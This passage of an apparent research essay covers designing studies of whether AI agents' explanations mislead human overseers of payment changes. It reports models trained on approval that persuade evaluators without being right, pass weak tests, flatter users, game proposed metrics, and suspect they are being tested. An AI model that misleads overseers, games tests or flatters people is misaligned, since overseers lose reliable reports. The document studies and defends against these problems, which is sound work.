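Having each overseer judge 20 faulty proposals instead of ten would reduce the number of overseers needed by only 17 per group. Each group would need at least 38 overseers, however many proposals each one judged. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1, which is a guess that a pilot study should replace with an estimate. If the correlation were 0.3, each group would need 142 overseers judging ten faulty proposals each.

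The study needs 365 overseers, in five groups of 73. If one proposal in five is faulty, each overseer has to judge 50 proposals, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. Requiring the stricter threshold of 0.05/3 throughout would raise the group size to about 98. A test of d′ would also need more people, because the approval rate for sound proposals is uncertain too. The best way to find out how many is to simulate the whole study using data from the pilot.

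Ruling out harm of a given size takes about as many people as detecting it. If the explanation makes no difference, about 72 overseers per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point rise in approved faults. Ruling out a five-point rise would take about four times as many overseers.

Few companies have 365 payments engineers. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts available for their task and used all of them, so they randomly assigned purchases, rather than people, to the conditions. They showed the conditions in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness could have affected their results. A payment company could recruit engineers from several firms, or begin with three groups: no explanation, the agent's own explanation and the persuasive one. Three groups would take 219 people, but they wouldn't show whether a better explanation was possible.

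### Faults unlike real ones

Airports have long used seeded faults. Software adds images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real luggage, a practice many countries require. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 security officers rate 600 of these images. By their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag.

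Officers might learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Overseers might similarly learn, for example, that planted faults always change a single line, and then miss a real fault spread across several files. Before the main study, the company could ask engineers to sort real past faults from planted ones, then drop any planted faults the engineers easily identified.

### Overseers who know it is a test

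Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted problems probably overstate how many real problems people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began checking more carefully after a poor result made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". But another put in less effort because the tasks seemed low-stakes. So a test could overstate or understate how well reviewers do at work.

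Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the absolute figures, because people in all the groups know they are in a study. But if an explanation does harm mainly by making people stop checking, it may do little harm to overseers who are determined to check everything, and the study would underestimate its harm in real work. The persuasive explanation wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because it might fool attentive people too.

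A partial solution is to put seeded faults into the overseers' ordinary queue, as airports do with baggage screeners. The overseers would agree to this in advance without knowing when to expect a fault, and the system would block any seeded fault they approved. They would still know that tests happen, but they could no longer be careful only on the day of the study.

### Harms that take months to appear

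An explanation that is harmless on the first day might do a lot of harm by the third month. Overseers who have read 500 accurate explanations may stop opening the test record, and a balanced explanation may stop helping once people start to skim it.

Short experiments suggest that vigilance can fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from six people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic saw in its testers as they answered more prompts.

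People may not correct themselves with experience, either. Jones and colleagues found that participants relied more on accurate AI advisers than on inaccurate ones only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. A payment overseer might hear about a double charge weeks later, or never, and is unlikely to connect it with the explanation that led them to approve the payment. Each participant had only five conversations, so the experiments can't show what happens over months.

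The company should repeat the measurements after, say, one month and three months, with new seeded faults and new knowledge questions. It should give some overseers no explanations throughout, so that it can separate the effect of the explanation from boredom with the job. Until the last measurement, overseers should get the same feedback they normally get at work. Airport officers get immediate feedback on the images they miss, which can make them better at the job, but overseers who got the same would learn to distrust a misleading explanation faster in the study than they would at work. After the last measurement, the company should tell overseers everything they missed.

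## What happens when models are trained on approval, or on these measures?

A company could use any of these measures to choose between two existing explanations or to train the model that writes the explanations. Training is riskier because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

Developers already train language models on people's ratings, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

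1. People rate a model's answers, or say which of two answers they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, since asking people about every answer would take too long.
3. They repeatedly adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

This can produce misleading explanations even if nobody wants them. Suppose the payment agent can write in a confident or a candid style, and reviewers approve its proposals at these rates:

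| Style | Sound proposals approved | Faulty proposals approved | All proposals approved, if one in five is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Candid | 80% | 20% | 68% |

Training on approval would favour the confident style, which gets three times as many faulty proposals approved. The confident style also weakens the incentive to write better code. If none of the agent's proposals were faulty, its approval rate would rise by 12 points with candid explanations but only 6 with confident ones.

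### Convincing people without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

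For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots' answers and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the tests the students tended to write.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
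|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but often passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their errors.

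Whether ordinary training would do the same is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reading model received such short extracts during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The reading model could therefore learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

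The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. The original researchers replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that cutting off text is common in training and that real reviewers don't have time to check long articles either.

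The critique makes the original result much weaker evidence about RLHF in general, but together the two experiments suggest when training on approval is dangerous. Being right is a good way to win approval when the reward reflects the facts and the model can find the right answer. But the model may learn only to persuade if the reward depends only on how an argument sounds, as it does when an overseer rates an agent's summaries without opening the code.

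Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. A company that tracked approval could easily have missed the improvement.

### Flattery gets good ratings, up to a point

People's ratings can also reward a model for agreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model different instructions and had a simulated user keep pressing it to accept wrong answers. The model was still right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly agreeable.

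Then 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one, and its users were also less satisfied. Accuracy was measured in a separate test, and the accuracy-first version may have seemed cold, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

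Other studies found a similar preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the quality of flattering answers 9% higher and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

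But people don't reward unlimited flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that quality ratings rose as answers became more supportive, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found that the agreeable versions were rated no higher than the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users often. Training on ratings may therefore favour mild agreement over gushing praise, and an overseer is less likely to notice mild agreement.

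These experiments measured ratings without training a model on them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on the effects of such training. In human preference data that Anthropic had collected, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

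### Training on decisions instead

An alternative to training on approval is to reward a model when people decide well. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of ratings, one given right after the customer decided what to buy and the other given after the customer had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. A larger language model played the customer during training. Afterwards, 200 people used the chatbots to shop for items with assigned requirements.

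| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average worth of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying an item that failed the requirement scored −1, buying the cheapest suitable item scored 1, and buying nothing scored 0. People who used the first chatbot would therefore have scored higher on average by buying nothing, but their immediate ratings did not reflect this.

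In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to training on the behavioural value of an explanation. They collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers about whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Each text came with an explanation that told readers what to look for but didn't give a verdict. With ordinary explanations, people were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

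The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how people would decide after reading a given text and explanation. They rewarded a language model with the logarithm of the simulator's predicted chance of a right decision. Under this rule, a fall from 20% to 10% lowers the reward about six times as much as a fall from 90% to 80%, so the reward can increase most where people are likely to go wrong. In a new randomised trial, people who saw the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time, at least eight percentage points more than with the alternatives, which included training on human preferences.

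This is the best evidence so far that developers can train explanations to improve human decisions, but it doesn't show that people understood more. Language models are good at this task on their own, and the reward favours any wording that leads readers to the right label, so the explanations may have worked partly by hinting at the model's verdict. Such hints would do harm whenever the verdict was wrong, as the written explanations of moles did. Researchers could test for hinting by looking separately at texts that the model would misjudge.

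### Training answers that people can check

Another approach is to reward answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model at OpenAI wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged them. The large model had to write convincing solutions, some correct and some deliberately incorrect. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions from earlier rounds, and then trained the large model to convince it.

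People had 45 seconds to check each solution. When the researchers trained the large model only to be correct, its solutions became hard to follow and people judged them less accurately. When they trained it with the verifier, people got better over the rounds at judging solutions from the model's honest role. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people got worse at judging solutions from its deceptive role. A model trained to write such subtle errors could help produce the persuasive explanations for a trial with overseers.

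The verifier needed this training against deception. In a small-scale version of training on approval, the researchers rewarded a model only for convincing an early verifier, itself a small model. The rewarded model could learn to convince the verifier while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right.

The model trained to write checkable solutions was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, while their version of the earlier method reached 22.3%. The rewritten solutions were shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them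 more easily.

For the payment system, a separate model could rewrite the agent's reasoning as steps that an engineer can rerun. But a faithful rewrite would preserve any wrong conclusion, so the engineer would still have to check the steps.

### How a model could game better measures

A model trained on scores from the six-question knowledge test could learn to teach those six answers and little else. Similarly, the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained learned to pass simple tests while failing many other tests.

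A model can also game values concordance if the reward depends on goals that overseers state after reading the model's explanation. It can raise its score by changing those goals, as when the invented overseer's weight for speed rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The shoppers in the chatbot study were assigned their requirements, so that study couldn't show whether training would have this effect. Low decisional conflict would be an especially poor thing to reward, because a model could achieve it by leaving out the alternatives.

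Training also takes far more judgements than people can provide, so developers use simulated people, who make different mistakes. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with some simulated customers, who were more polite and volunteered more information. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulations could either underestimate or overestimate success with real users. Agents succeeded with 30.8% of real users on tasks where they always failed with simulated ones, but with only 39% of real users on tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated ones. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports that simulated participants in website tests can miss mistakes that many real people make.

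For training explanations, the more serious problem is a simulator that doesn't make the mistakes people make. If simulated overseers always open the test record, the payment agent gains nothing by mentioning a gap in it. The audit in which a language model stood in for human judges has the same weakness. Shu and colleagues measured the effect by training a second simulator on a language model's decisions instead of people's. The resulting explanations brought people's accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 63.8% when the simulator was trained on people's decisions.

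Simulation can still work. The shopping chatbot learned entirely from simulated customers but helped real ones too, and solutions that were easier for the small verifier to check were also easier for people to check. In both cases, researchers learned this only by testing people.

Several safeguards could make gaming harder or easier to detect.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What researchers have tried |
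|---|---|---|
| Keep some test items out of training | Explanations that teach only the test | Wen and colleagues did this with program tests; apparently nobody has with knowledge questions for overseers |
| Record goals beforehand and hide them from the model | Explanations that change people's goals | Liang and colleagues assigned the goals; training on people's own recorded goals seems untested |
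| Run new trials with people | Simulated overseers who err differently | Shu, Liang and Kirchner, each with colleagues, all did this |
| Keep whole measures out of training | Gains on the rewarded score alone | Liang and colleagues also ran separate tests of truthfulness, on which the chatbot trained after outcomes did better |

These safeguards become less reliable with repeated use. If a company retrains its model each time an explanation fails the held-back questions, the questions gradually become part of the training, so the company has to keep writing new ones. Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one model did so in 96% of cases. The explanations models give in a trial may therefore differ from those they give in use.

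### When nobody can establish the right answer

Most of these training methods rely on known answers, which were available for the maths problems and the texts by people and AI. But an overseer may have to judge a large change to the payment system that no one at the company fully understands.

Sometimes giving people more time is enough to produce an answer to check against. In the reading task, the "right" answers were those that three to five people chose without a time limit. A company could have a few engineers spend a day on a proposal, then check whether an explanation brings hurried overseers closer to the engineers' conclusion. This wouldn't work if the engineers shared the overseers' blind spots.

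Simulated outcomes are another substitute. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the explanation can't influence the simulation. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward a flawed explanation. If the simulation of the retry rule leaves out banks that confirm late, an explanation that also leaves them out will lose no points.

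Researchers can also test for consistency. Naveed and Fain gave the model 1,591 personal disputes, each told once from either side. The strongly agreeable version told both people they weren't in the wrong in 63% of disputes, compared with 19% for the accuracy-first version. Both people may occasionally be blameless, but a large difference between versions of a model suggests that one is telling people what they want to hear. The payment company could tell the agent in one session that the overseer favours release and in another that they favour holding, then check whether the agent's account of the risks changes.

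Finally, the company could plant a fault in a copy of a proposal. Even if nobody knows whether the original is sound, the copy is worse, so overseers should be less willing to approve it. If one group sees the original and another sees the copy, each with the agent's explanation, the difference in approval shows whether people can still notice the fault when they have the explanation. This method covers only faults that someone can think of planting, which may not include the ones a more capable agent would make.
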